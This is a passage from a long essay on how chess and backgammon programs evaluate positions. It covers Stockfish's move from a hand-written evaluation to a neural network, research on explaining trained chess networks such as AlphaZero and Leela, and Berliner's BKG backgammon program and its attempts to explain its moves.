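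The first network therefore learned from the answers of a program whose evaluation people could read. Later networks could learn from searches that used earlier networks, so the answers could improve with each round. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program like AlphaZero, improves in a similar way, and Stockfish's developers later used its data.

### The test of August 2020

Stockfish's developers merged the network into the program on 6 August 2020. In their announcement, the Stockfish team published two matches between the network and the hand-written evaluation:

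| | 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move, one thread | 20 seconds plus 0.2 per move, eight threads |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Network's wins | 24,193 | 12,756 |
| Network's losses | 8,543 | 2,677 |
| Draws | 27,264 | 24,567 |
| Elo difference | 92.8 ± 2.1 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |

In the larger match, the network's score was

(24,193 + ½ × 27,264) / 60,000 = 0.630

Stockfish with the neural network took 63% of the points, winning about 40% of the games and losing 14%. With more time and more threads, the Elo difference hardly changed, but the network version won 83% of the decisive games, up from 74%.

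Of the tests of a network in chess, this one comes closest to a controlled comparison. Both versions ran the same search on the same kind of hardware with the same amount of time, and they played enough games that luck is very unlikely to explain the result. The network won by 93 Elo points even though it roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could search per second, from about 100 million to 50 million according to cp4space. A later Stockfish lost 68 Elo points when its updating shortcut was switched off. If the slower search lost the network about as much, it would have led by about 160 points had both versions searched the same number of positions. This estimate is rough because it combines tests of different versions, but the network evidently evaluated positions better than its 93-point lead suggests.

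Some of the remaining differences favour the hand-written evaluation. Developers had spent years improving it and tuning the search to it, and the search had not yet been tuned to the network. By contrast, one or a few people could train a competitive network within days, according to *Stockfish NNUE*. But they started from training scores that the mature hand-written evaluation had helped to produce, so the network benefited from some of the earlier work.

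The old evaluation was still faster than the network, so later in August 2020 the developers made Stockfish a hybrid. It used the network for positions where material was fairly balanced and the hand-written evaluation for the rest. When one side is a queen ahead, a rough evaluation is good enough. The change made the program up to 10% faster and added about 20 Elo points. Stockfish 12, released that September, contained both evaluations.

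### Why the later figure of 250 points is less informative

Stockfish's current documentation gives a much larger difference, with the hand-written evaluation "about 250 Elo points weaker" than the network. It doesn't give a match result or time control for this figure, and the comparison was no longer on equal terms by the time the hand-written evaluation was removed.

The developers had left the hand-written evaluation unchanged since Stockfish 12 while they improved the network and its training data. They had also adapted the rest of the program to the network. For instance, Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230715-0716* (2023) records that Linmiao Xu changed how Stockfish scales the network's output according to the number of pawns, using automatically tuned values. Because of such adjustments, the search probably suits the old evaluation less well than it did in 2020.

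The 2020 test compared a new network with a mature hand-written evaluation, in a search built around the hand-written one. By the time the gap was measured at 250 points, the network had matured, the search was built around it, and the developers had abandoned the hand-written evaluation. Some of the extra 157 points must come from better networks, but nobody can tell from the two totals how many. The gap would presumably be smaller if the developers had spent those three years retuning the old evaluation on the new data, and the search along with it.

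### The removal and the objection to it

The developers removed Stockfish's hand-written evaluation in the summer of 2023. By then, the program used it only in positions where one side's material advantage had nearly decided the game. Next Chess Move lists three tests of 100,000 games each, in which Stockfish was 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo points weaker without the hand-written evaluation. But the change removed about a quarter of Stockfish's code.

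Those 2 points measure what the old evaluation added to a program that already had a network and used the old evaluation only in lopsided positions. As with Schröder's pawn terms, they don't measure what the chess knowledge was worth by itself.

The first release without the hand-written evaluation was Stockfish 16.1, in 2024. Some accounts credit Stockfish 16, but the Stockfish team mentioned the removal in its notes for 16.1 and not in its announcement of 16. Version 16.1 also introduced a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to decide, the last ones the old evaluation had handled. Between the two releases, in September 2023, the developers had brought back a readable evaluation in a very simple form, a function that counts only material, to save time in search.

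The removal upset the developer of ShashChess, a program based on Stockfish. Posting as amchess in the discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, the developer argued that the old evaluation could have stayed as an option without weakening the program, and that it was useful for teaching. A human player gains little from losing to a program rated hundreds of points above the world champion. Stockfish can be set to play at a lower level, but amchess complained that this makes it play random mistakes more often, and wanted a handicap based on the old evaluation's named terms instead. In amchess's view, Stockfish's developers cared only about strength and not about people who wanted to improve.

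The developers said they removed the old evaluation because it had become unimportant for strength and they saw little need to keep maintaining it or trying to integrate it with the network. A programmer called syzygy defended the decision in the forum, arguing that the official Stockfish had never let users change the weights, so anyone who wanted to experiment with them already needed a modified version and could keep the old code there. Older versions also remained available. Syzygy agreed that there was room for weaker and more adjustable programs, but didn't think Stockfish had to be one of them. He called the removal a judgement call by the maintainers and said that testing the old evaluation used computing time without making Stockfish stronger. ShashChess kept the old evaluation for its handicap mode.

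On the narrow question of who should maintain the code, syzygy's argument seems right. Keeping the old evaluation would not have kept Stockfish readable, because in 2022 the program was choosing most of its moves with the network. A player who printed the old evaluation's table that year could learn something about chess from the named rows, but the table would not have faithfully explained the moves the network chose.

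### Chess concepts return as inputs

Stockfish's developers had kept the old code partly because they hoped it would lead to new inputs for the network. When they removed it, they wrote that this idea "did not materialize". Yet two years later they gave the network inputs that resemble rows of the old table.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) describes these "threat inputs". Roughly, each one represents a pair of pieces on particular squares, where the first piece attacks the square of the second. In the rook-against-knight endgame, one pair is White's rook on d1 and Black's knight on d5. Another is Black's pawn on e6 and the knight, which it protects. Stockfish took the idea from the programs Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess, not from its own old evaluation. The work took more than half a year and involved a discussion of over 11,000 messages.

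The old evaluation gave a fixed number of points for a rook's attack on a poorly defended knight. The network instead takes the attack as an input, and the attack's effect on the score depends on everything else in the position. A developer can therefore see which inputs the network receives, but not how it combines them into a score.

Threat inputs slow the program down. In *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025), a forum discussion among Hai and others, syzygy explained that they also make the evaluation more accurate, but that the program needs enough thinking time for this to make up for the lost speed. The test results fit that explanation. The program gained about 2 Elo points in the fastest of three tests, 4 in a slower one and 7 in the slowest. In *Threat inputs and engine eval stability* (2026), sscg13, who submitted the change, wrote that the fixed loss of speed is worthwhile only with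 a large network.

The Stockfish team released the new inputs in Stockfish 18 (2026) and reported a gain of up to 46 Elo points over Stockfish 17. That total includes gains from improvements to the search and the training. Pohl (2026), in *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*, tested a January 2026 development version against 15 other programs and rated it 22 Elo points above Stockfish 17.1.

In February 2026, sscg13 removed the inputs to Stockfish's neural network for a piece attacking a king, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026). Check is one of the most basic ideas in chess, but the program passed its test without these inputs, and the network became 13 megabytes smaller. Perhaps the search already handles checks well enough.

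Stockfish 19, also from 2026, dropped further threat inputs as redundant and added "pawn-pair features". Doubled, isolated and backward pawns, which the old evaluation measured directly, are all relations between pawns, so inputs for pairs of pawns bring the network closer to the old evaluation in this respect. The release also removed the small second network, which had been performing badly in some positions. The Stockfish team reported a gain of up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18, again from several changes together.

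The squares of the pieces determine attacks and pawn structure, so in principle the network could have learned to compute both from them. Explicit inputs helped anyway, which suggests that human concepts can still reduce the computation a small network has to do. The developers kept the concepts that helped the program win games, and the network learned in training how to combine them.

### What "one pawn ahead" now means

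The network also changed what the score Stockfish shows its users means. Chess programs traditionally measured the score in pawns, so +1.00 meant an advantage worth one pawn. This was almost literally true when the evaluation was a weighted sum. But as Stockfish's documentation explains, the network's output is much less tied to material, so the old unit lost its clear meaning.

Since Stockfish 15.1, released in December 2022, an evaluation of +1.00 has meant that Stockfish would win half its games from that position against an equally strong opponent. The Stockfish team presented this as a way to keep evaluations consistent across versions. They fitted the scale to games that Stockfish had played against itself with 60 seconds a side, plus 0.6 seconds per move. If the better side almost never loses at +1.00, the other half of the games are draws, and the expected score is about 0.75 points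 per game. At 0.00, a draw is nearly certain, and a win and a loss are equally likely.

The new unit makes the total easier to interpret, since a person can check it by playing out many games from the same position, but it doesn't explain how the network arrives at that total. Stockfish 11 could split its score into named parts, while today's score is a single forecast that can't be broken down this way. The forecast also applies only under the conditions of those games. Between two club players, either side may well win from a position scored +1.00.

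### Did the gain come from opacity?

Stockfish's neural network differed from its hand-written evaluation in several ways at once, and some of these differences conflict with readability more than others. The loss of readability did not itself make the program stronger.

The network had three advantages over the hand-written evaluation. First, it was trained on scores from searches, although developers can tune hand-written terms on the same scores. Second, it had millions of weights, far more than anyone could set by hand, but an evaluation that large can still be broken down into separate terms. Third, its clipped layers let the effect of one piece depend on many others at once. This third difference makes the evaluation harder to read than the other two do, although the old evaluation also had some interactions, as in king safety. The 2020 test measured all three advantages together, so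 its 93-point gain can't be divided among them.

Other programs have made the same switch, and their results add a little evidence. Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, built a network for xiangqi (Chinese chess). They took positions from 44,000 games between masters and 30,000 between programs, and kept only quiet ones, in which the immediate evaluation was close to the result of a search. Their network was about 100 Elo stronger than the program's previous evaluation and won 65% of the games.

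That looks like the Stockfish result, but the old evaluation was much cruder. It used only piece-square tables, which give each piece a value for each square, so it had no terms for mobility or for pieces working together. The training scores came from the same tables. A perfect copy of the tables would have played no better, so the gain probably depended on what search added to the scores, though the paper doesn't make clear whether the network learned from scores computed with or without search. It also doesn't give the number of games.

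A network can also beat a hand-written evaluation without learning from one. znx (2026), in *New engine releases & news H1 2026*, reported that the chess program Rudim gained about 200 Elo points when a network replaced its hand-written evaluation. The network started from random weights and learned only from Rudim's games against itself. It has fewer than 50,000 weights, a tiny fraction of the number in Stockfish's network. Rudim's hand-written evaluation was probably much easier to beat than Stockfish's, though.

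Ratsu gained the most. In the same discussion as znx, its developer, Eetu Rantala, reported that version 2.0.0, which uses a network, was 331 Elo points stronger than version 1.2.0. That corresponds to an expected score of 0.87 per game against the older version. Rantala estimated the new version's rating at about 2640, far below the best programs on the same list. A weak program has more to gain from any better evaluation, and other changes between the two releases may have contributed.

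The chess program Facón gained about as much without a network. Its developer, CMCanavessi, found that a mistake in the code had switched off king safety in the middlegame for several versions, and correcting it added 224 Elo points. For the next version, CMCanavessi collected all 934 weights of the hand-written evaluation in one list, tuned them by computer and added terms for features such as the pawns in front of the king. That version was about 250 points stronger again, and it can still print how much each named term contributes to a score. Some sensible ideas failed, such as a bonus for a rook behind a passed pawn, which follows a rule found in many chess books but made Facón about 9 points weaker. Together, the two rounds of work on Facón's readable evaluation still added more than Ratsu gained by switching to a network, so a gap of 200 or 300 points at this level may be due more to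 an unfinished hand-written evaluation than to a limit on readable ones.

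## Explaining chess networks after they are trained

When Stockfish switched to a network, its users lost the table of named terms that accounted for each score. Researchers have since tried to recover something like that table from trained networks. Their methods don't lower a program's Elo rating because they don't change the network's weights. It remains uncertain how much of the network's computation such an explanation covers, and whether it accurately describes the part it covers.

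### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

The commonest method is probing. It works on the unnamed numbers, called activations, that each layer of a network computes. To probe for a concept such as mobility, a researcher computes its value in many positions with an ordinary program, then trains a second, much simpler model to predict that value from the activations. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations of one layer, the usual probe is a weighted sum:

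predicted concept = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Training adjusts only the probe's weights and the constant b. If the probe predicts well in positions it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about the concept that a weighted sum can extract.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed a network that had never seen a human game. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and added 116 of their own, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. Each layer has 16,384 activations. The probes learned from up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most of their weights to zero, and the researchers tested them on 30,000 others. They scored numerical concepts by

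r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

so a perfect probe scores 1 and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

Probes found many concepts in the network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer early version of the paper, reports that probes predicted Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards, once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. Probes on the raw input or on an untrained network did badly for most concepts, so training must have made the information accessible. A probe could also detect whether the opponent was threatening mate in one, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer. The network therefore seems to compute some of the opponent's replies before the search starts.

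The number of pawns on the same colour as a bishop was hard to read at any layer, and a few other concepts scored close to zero throughout. Most of these involved pawns, and the penalty may be part of the reason, because information about pawns is spread over many squares. Stockfish's imbalance term could be read from early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs. The later layers may have used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't detect. When McGrath and colleagues instead split the activations into recurring patterns, without using any human concepts, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers, which are closest to the choice of move.

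In 12 test positions, the probe for Stockfish's total score rated White's position far higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search follows the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

### How much the old table explains of Stockfish's network

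Stockfish 14.1 still contained both its old evaluation table and its neural network, so Pálsson and Björnsson could compare them. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, they used 100,000 positions to find the weights on the table's 13 rows that best reproduced the network's score. Even the best weights accounted for less than half of the variation in that score.

They also estimated each row's share of the fit, by averaging how much the row improved it when added to different combinations of the others:

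| Row | Share for the old evaluation | Share for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |

The network's 13 shares add up to about 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with a total below one half, so the ranking is safer to rely on than the sizes. Material ranks first in both evaluations. King safety, at least as the old formula calculates it, matters much less in the network's evaluation.

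Probes gave similar results. They could read every concept better after the network's first layer than from the input, and the "winnable" row more than four times as well, but they still matched king safety and threats poorly. Pálsson and Björnsson then looked at positions in which the network and Stockfish's old evaluation gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. They found that the network was better at judging forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, while the old evaluation often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king at once. The probe's low score for king safety therefore showed only that the network had no close counterpart to Stockfish's formula. The network had apparently learned a better way to judge king safety, one that nobody had named or written as a formula. It had also learned to recognise some threats that the old evaluation could find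 only with the help of search.

### Readable but not used

A layer can contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use. It can also contain something that merely tends to accompany the concept, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can't distinguish this from the concept itself. Researchers could test whether the network uses a concept by changing only that concept in a position and checking whether the output changes, but this is seldom possible in chess. For example, if a queen stands between its own king and an enemy rook, moving the queen out of the rook's reach removes the threat to capture it but leaves the king in check. Researchers can instead alter the activations directly, but this may produce combinations that never occur in play and have no meaning for the later layers.

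In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson tried removing concepts from the training data. To remove the bishop pair, for example, they discarded every position in which only one side had two bishops, then trained Stockfish 15.1's network from scratch on the rest. Each restricted network played 9,000 games against a network trained on all the data, with both searching to the same depth.

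| Situation removed from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The last concept was a control, designed to be useless, and removing it made no clear difference. Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair about equally well in the normal network, yet the bishop pair was worth twice as much Elo. Across the six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the Elo loss was 0.69. The drop in the probe's accuracy from the normal network to the restricted one was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.83, or 0.92 when the probe was itself a small neural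 network. Six concepts are very few for a correlation, but the bishop and knight pairs are enough to show that a probe's accuracy doesn't measure a concept's importance.

Linear probes can also miss information that is present. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a network to compress a position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it from those numbers alone. As training went on, the rebuilt position showed White's queen more accurately, so the 32 numbers must have contained information about it. Yet a linear probe became worse at telling from them whether White had a queen. A neural network used as a probe did find the information. But a powerful probe may compute the concept from simpler information, which is why McGrath and colleagues had chosen a weak one.

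Removing a concept's positions from the training data also removes whatever else those positions had in common, and few people can afford to retrain a large network for each concept. Removal is also incomplete. The network that had never seen a position with a queen on only one side still valued a queen at only about half a pawn less than normal, so it must have inferred most of the queen's value from other positions. The loss of 31.6 points is therefore a poor measure of how much knowing a queen's value adds to playing strength. An average over 9,000 games also can't show whether a concept decided a particular move.

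### A solution computed and then overridden

Even a computation that influences the output may not determine it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies a network from Leela Chess Zero that assigns a probability to each legal move. Other researchers had found that this network looks ahead. When it solves a puzzle, its activations contain information about later moves of the solution, and disturbing that information lowers the probability it gives the correct first move.

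The network has 15 layers. Sandmann and colleagues passed the activations of each layer straight to the final stage, which shows the move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. Without search, the choices improve steadily, from a rating of 351 for the input alone to 2268 for the whole network. The whole network solved 88.6% of 10,000 puzzles. In many of the puzzles it failed, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first and a later layer replaced it.

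The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found the look-ahead largely intact. A probe could read the third move of the solution with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In one mate-in-two puzzle, they cut a single connection that carried information from the square of the third move to the square of the first, and the probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the look-ahead affected the output, but the network still chose another move. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% of them the network chose a quiet move instead.

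That suggested a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, the researchers calculated how much each legal move changes one of Stockfish 8's old terms and averaged the changes, weighting each move by the probability a layer gives it. If a layer gave 70% to a capture that costs 20 points of king safety and 30% to a retreat that gains 10, the result would be

0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10 = −11

and the layer would count as favouring risk. The early and middle layers leaned towards attack, and the late layers increasingly favoured protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

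Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activations near the end of the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats. The network now solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set, its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, a much larger gain than random shifts produced. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the activations and the moves changed as predicted. However, they tested only one network and used Stockfish's evaluation terms as stand-ins for whatever it computes.

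It also doesn't show that Leela would win more games by taking more risks. Puzzles are chosen because a surprising move wins, and the best setting also failed 129 puzzles that the network had previously solved. With enough search, Leela finds the forgotten solutions anyway. But the result is awkward for anyone explaining the network, because a correct account of its look-ahead in these positions would usually have led them to predict the wrong move.

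### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that chess players don't yet have. They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, because the stronger version's choice may depend on a concept that the weaker one lacks.

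From AlphaZero's search they took the line of play it rated best and several it rated worse. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as few and as small weights as possible, such that

v · z(best line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

at every move along the lines. Here z is the list of activations after that move, and v · z is their weighted sum. Whatever v measures, the best line has more of it. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) The same approach works reasonably well on concepts people already know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version, the inequality held in 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces and in 92% for a set of strategic themes, but in only 76% for Stockfish's terms.

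The researchers applied two filters to the candidate concepts, which left fewer than 2 in 100. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. They kept the concept only if this early version improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter tested whether a concept was new. They kept it only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept's vector v more accurately than activations from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

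Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took a three-part test. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's lines of play for the same puzzles, and finally they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

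| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. Results got better on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But that error looks too small. Calculated across the concepts, the standard error for eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles can't be below about 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure implies. A cruder check gives a similar result. If each of the ten changes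 had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, eight or more would have been gains about 5% of the time.

The larger problem is that nobody took the second test without the lesson. The grandmasters may have learned only that strange moves tend to be correct in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players of this standard look for such moves anyway, and they call the study a proof of concept. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions would have helped to show whether the grandmasters learned more than that, as the random positions did for the artificial student.

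One of the puzzles shows what the players were learning. The grandmaster developed White's bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, provokes Black into attacking it with the h-pawn, and then retreats to e3. The apparently wasted move matters in a line that follows, where White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better there because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weak, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles from this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

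The researchers concede that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with the others from the same concept. They linked the concept to known ones, such as space, but could describe it only loosely. The grandmasters may well have learned something from AlphaZero, but neither they nor the researchers can state the rule or say how much it contributes to a score.

### Sharing a score among the pieces

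A player who wants to know why a position is good may prefer an explanation that refers to the pieces. In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, Spinnato (2025) removes pieces, has Stockfish evaluate what is left, and uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result, to split the score among the pieces. He first converts the score into a number between 0 (Black wins) and 1 (White wins), with 0.5 for a draw. A piece's Shapley value is the average change in that number when the piece is added to the board, across every possible order of adding the pieces. The kings always stay on the board, and a board with only kings scores 0.5.

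Take a drawn position in which White has two rooks, A and B, against a queen. For illustration, suppose that one or two rooks against a bare king score 1, a queen against a bare king scores 0, and a queen against one rook scores 0.1. There are six possible orders:

| Order of adding | Rook A | Rook B | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, queen | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A, queen, B | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
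| B, A, queen | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| B, queen, A | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| Queen, A, B | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Queen, B, A | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Average | +0.32 | +0.32 | −0.63 |

Apart from rounding, the three averages cancel out, and the total is 0.5, the score for a draw. The method's main attraction is that the values always add up to the full score. Spinnato's own example is a similar drawn position, where the two rooks exactly offset the queen.

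The values are easy to misread, however. Removing the queen would raise White's score from 0.5 to 1, a change of 0.5 rather than 0.63. The larger number comes from averaging over boards with fewer pieces than the actual position. A piece can also get credit for another piece's value. In the endgame with a rook against a knight, Black's pawn on e6 protects the knight on d5. Without the pawn, and with White to move, the rook can take the knight without being recaptured, so part of the knight's value goes to the pawn.

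Some of Spinnato's results make sense to a chess player. In one position, a trapped black rook is worth 0.32 to Black, while White's active rook is worth 0.56 to White. In another, which Black is winning, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour because without it White would deliver checkmate on several of the reduced boards. A player could learn from this pattern, although White can't use it in the game. These are selected examples, and Spinnato didn't test whether the values help people to play or to predict the engine.

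Removing pieces can also produce positions that can't occur. If a black knight shields its king from a white rook and it is White's turn, removing the knight leaves a position where White could capture the king. Stockfish can't evaluate that position, so Spinnato's program gives the move to Black. The knight's value then includes the effect of the change of turn. If the position is still invalid, the program scores it as a draw. If White had been winning easily, the drop to 0.5 would make the removed piece look important, even though the drop came only from the default score. Other positions are legal but unlike those that arise in games, and a network trained on ordinary positions may evaluate them poorly.

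With 30 pieces besides the kings, there are more than a billion possible boards, so Spinnato samples at most 10,000 and gives Stockfish a tenth of a second to score each, which can take about 17 minutes in total. The scores come from Stockfish's search as well as its network, so the values describe the whole program's evaluation and don't show how the network reached its number.

### From numbers to words

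Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the research on AlphaZero, described in words how the network's play changed during training. He compared games between versions from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. He thought that the version from 16,000 steps misjudged material and that the one from 32,000 steps had largely mastered it. After that, he saw the biggest improvement in king safety, especially in judging which attacks would succeed. His account fits a separate calculation by McGrath and colleagues, who predicted the network's evaluation from the terms in Stockfish's evaluation and found that material became important early in training and king safety later.

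Kramnik also suggested that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. McGrath and colleagues tested this by having successive versions play 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. The version from 64,000 training steps was 365 Elo points stronger than the one from 32,000 in the sharp openings and 343 points stronger in the quiet ones. From 64,000 to 128,000 steps, the gaps were 152 and 123. Progress was slightly faster in sharp positions both times, but positional skill should have been catching up by the second comparison, so the support for his idea is weak.

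Verbal explanations of single moves are harder to check. Researchers have trained language models to write commentary by imitating comments in online forums, but such text can sound right whatever the program computed, a risk Lipton described. But DecodeChess, a commercial service, mentions a concept only if a large search shows that the concept affects the course of the game, according to McGrath and colleagues. Pálsson and Björnsson found its explanations still rather basic in 2023, and its methods are unpublished.

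Words also limit what an explanation can contain. Schut and colleagues point out that any description of a new concept will resemble old ones, because our words refer to ideas we already have. This is partly why they taught the grandmasters with examples.

A search can confirm that a comment about a position is true. If it shows that a knight on d5 wins the game, a player can safely learn from that, even if the network gave the position a high score for another reason. Someone who wants to know when the network will misjudge a position needs the actual reason for its score, and the methods described here recover only parts of it. These methods don't reduce playing strength because they leave the network unchanged, but this also means that nothing in the network's training makes it match the explanation.

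## Backgammon: a program that explained its moves and a network that played better

Evaluation is easier to separate from search in backgammon than in chess. Two players roll dice and race 15 checkers each around a track of 24 points and off the end. Two or more checkers block a point, while a single checker, called a blot, can be hit and sent back to the start. With 21 different rolls each turn and about 20 ways to play each, a program that looks one turn further ahead faces over 400 times as many positions, so deep search is impractical. Early programs evaluated the position after each legal move and played the move with the highest score. Explaining such a move only requires explaining why one evaluation was higher than another.

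### BKG's changing weights

Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, spent six years on a chess program before he turned to backgammon. He writes in *Computer Backgammon* (1980) that he wanted a game in which a program could judge positions without exhaustive analysis. His first evaluation was a weighted sum like Shannon's, but a constant weight could express only a feature's average importance. A blockade, for example, is valuable while opposing checkers are stuck behind it and worthless once they have all passed.

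Berliner next sorted positions into classes and gave each class its own evaluation. The program improved, but scores from different classes were hard to compare. In one position, a player who rolled a six and a five could either turn the game into a pure race or keep the two sides in contact. The program could compare two races, or two contact positions, but it had trouble comparing a race with a contact position.

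His third design used a single function again, with weights that vary:

value = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

Each f is a feature and each a is an "application coefficient", which changes slowly and smoothly with other features of the position. Suppose, for illustration, that a blockade of strength 6 has a coefficient equal to the fraction of four opposing checkers still behind it. It is then worth 6 points at first, 1.5 when one checker is left and nothing after that. Stockfish's gradual shift from middlegame to endgame weights works on the same principle. Berliner called his method SNAC, for smoothness, nonlinearity and application coefficients, and used it for about 30 strategies. He reported these results:

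| Test | Before SNAC | With SNAC |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook problems solved | 45% | 66% |
| Wins against the best commercial machine | 56% | 78% |
| Wins against earlier versions of itself | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| Matches against people | 0–2 | 3–1 |

The matches against people are far too few to prove anything, but the other results all agree with them. Berliner had added little backgammon knowledge between the two versions, so most of the gain must have come from how the function combined its features. The new function was harder to work out by hand, but each feature still had a name.

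### The match against Villa

On 15 July 1979, in Monte Carlo, BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa 7–1 in a match to 7 points, a day after he won the world championship. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, calls this the first time a machine beat a world champion in any recognised intellectual activity.

The match lasted only five games, and luck helped decide two of them. Backgammon players can offer to double the stake, and an opponent who refuses loses the current stake at once. In the third game, BKG accepted a double that it should have refused, and it won only because a run of bad rolls forced Villa to expose his checkers. In the last game, BKG was behind in the race, then rolled a total of 31 points more than Villa over 12 turns each. Berliner gives the standard deviation of a single roll as 4.3, so the standard deviation of the difference over 24 rolls is about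 21, and luck this good should occur roughly one time in 14. Even then, BKG had only about a 20% chance of winning, but it rolled a double six and took off its last four checkers.

Berliner analysed the games afterwards and found that BKG had missed the best play in 8 of the 73 positions where it had a choice. Villa's play was almost always technically correct. After the match, Berliner told Villa they both knew that Villa was the better player, and he rated BKG as an advanced intermediate.

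### QBKG and the problem of giving reasons

Berliner also wanted the program to teach. In 1980 he sketched a dialogue in which a user picks questions from a list. The program answers that the user's advantage is a lead in the race and that the user's blockade is "moderately strong". It can also explain what a blockade is and what its strength depends on.

*The QBKG System* (Berliner and Ackley, 1982) presented a program that produced critical analyses of possible moves in a wide variety of positions. The program arranged its knowledge in a hierarchy, with related terms grouped under broader headings, so that it could compare two moves heading by heading.

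They compared two ways of representing knowledge by how well a program plays with each, how robust it is and how well it can explain itself. A program made of separate rules can cite the rule it applied, but rules have sharp boundaries, like those between Berliner's classes of positions. In *Making Judgments*, Berliner (1980) argued that smooth functions tend to outperform hand-coded cases as a subject gets larger. But a smooth function doesn't supply reasons the way a rule does. Nearly every term differs a little between two moves, and the arithmetic doesn't show how large a difference must be to be worth mentioning. QBKG kept the smooth functions and had to produce explanations from them.

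In the first game against Villa, BKG had to leave a blot. One play left a blot that 11 of the 36 possible rolls would hit, but it also left two checkers stranded far from help, where they would probably be exposed later. BKG moved those two checkers instead, leaving a blot that 13 rolls would hit. An explanation based on safety would be that this move is slightly riskier now and much safer later. Any backgammon player can understand that, and it would be a faithful summary if those two terms decided the choice. But words like "slightly" discard the exact amounts, and a dozen small omitted differences might together outweigh those it mentions.

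Berliner and Ackley's demonstration shows that a program can produce sensible comparisons from a smooth evaluation, but how often a player would learn something true from them depends on the evaluation as well as the wording. In the eight positions that BKG misplayed against Villa, a faithful explanation would have given the program's reasons for an inferior move. That would help a developer looking for the fault, but it could mislead a student.

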